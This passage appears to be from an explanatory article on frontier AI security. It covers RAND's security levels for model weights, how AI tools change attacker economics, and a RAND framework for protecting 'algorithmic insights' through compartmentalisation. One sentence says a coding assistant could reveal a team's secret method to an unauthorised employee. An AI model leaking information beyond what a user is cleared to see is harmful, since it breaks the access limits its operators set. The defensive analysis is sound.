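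If they count people instead, a company can remain at SL3 while its risk rises. Suppose it stops 90 percent of such attacks, and attempts are independent. If criminals can now launch four attacks for what one used to cost, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 10 percent to about 34 percent.

Some security measures go out of date sooner than others. Deadlines for installing updates become outdated as attackers get faster, but a limit on outgoing data slows a thief equally whether a person or an AI agent found the way in. Cheaper labour from AI doesn't give a criminal group everything a state has, such as legal cover or access to communications networks.

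Defenders can use AI too, as Google argues, but Nevo is less optimistic about how quickly they can adopt it. Attackers can use a new tool immediately, while a company may have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems.

RAND kept the same attacker classes in 2026, but a developer could make clear which AI tools it assumes attackers have by promising to stop "an attacker with $1 million and the best AI tools available at the time". Readers would then know that the promise would get harder to keep each year.

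### What weight security leaves unprotected

A company can keep its model weights safe and still lose the knowledge it used to make them. For a 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how to protect such "algorithmic insights", which include model designs, training methods and ways to make a finished model run more efficiently.

Such insights can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved about every eight months the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance. At that rate, a thief who stole two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. The thief would still need chips, data and skilled staff, but could also use the insights to improve every later model.

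Limits on outgoing data do little to protect training methods. Even at 5 kilobits per second, a two-kilobyte description of a method would leave an enclave in about three seconds. An employee could also memorise it or mention it in casual conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors. Most also apply to model weights, but six are new, including careless or malicious former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing information out of staff in conversation. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend on company mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

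AI tools can also leak insights. A coding assistant with access to a whole codebase might reveal one team's secret method to an employee on another team who isn't authorized to see it.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The divisions get stricter with each of the five insight levels, and each level also includes the protections from the weight-security level with the same number.

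| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on important devices |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; strict travel rules; staff must report certain relationships |
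| ISL5 | Nobody works across the most sensitive compartments; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

The higher levels would make research much harder, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts generally agreed that these measures were costly but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for some physical protections that former intelligence officials and their colleagues mostly considered essential. RAND takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and some may do more good if published.

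The distinction matters most for models that speed up AI research. Google recommends only SL3 for them because it expects the speed-up to depend on a company's workflows as well as the weights. That is a reason to spend less on protecting the weights and to protect the workflows too, which RAND's security levels for weights do not cover. A company could meet Google's recommendation and still lose much of what makes its research faster to a competitor that hires one of its engineers.
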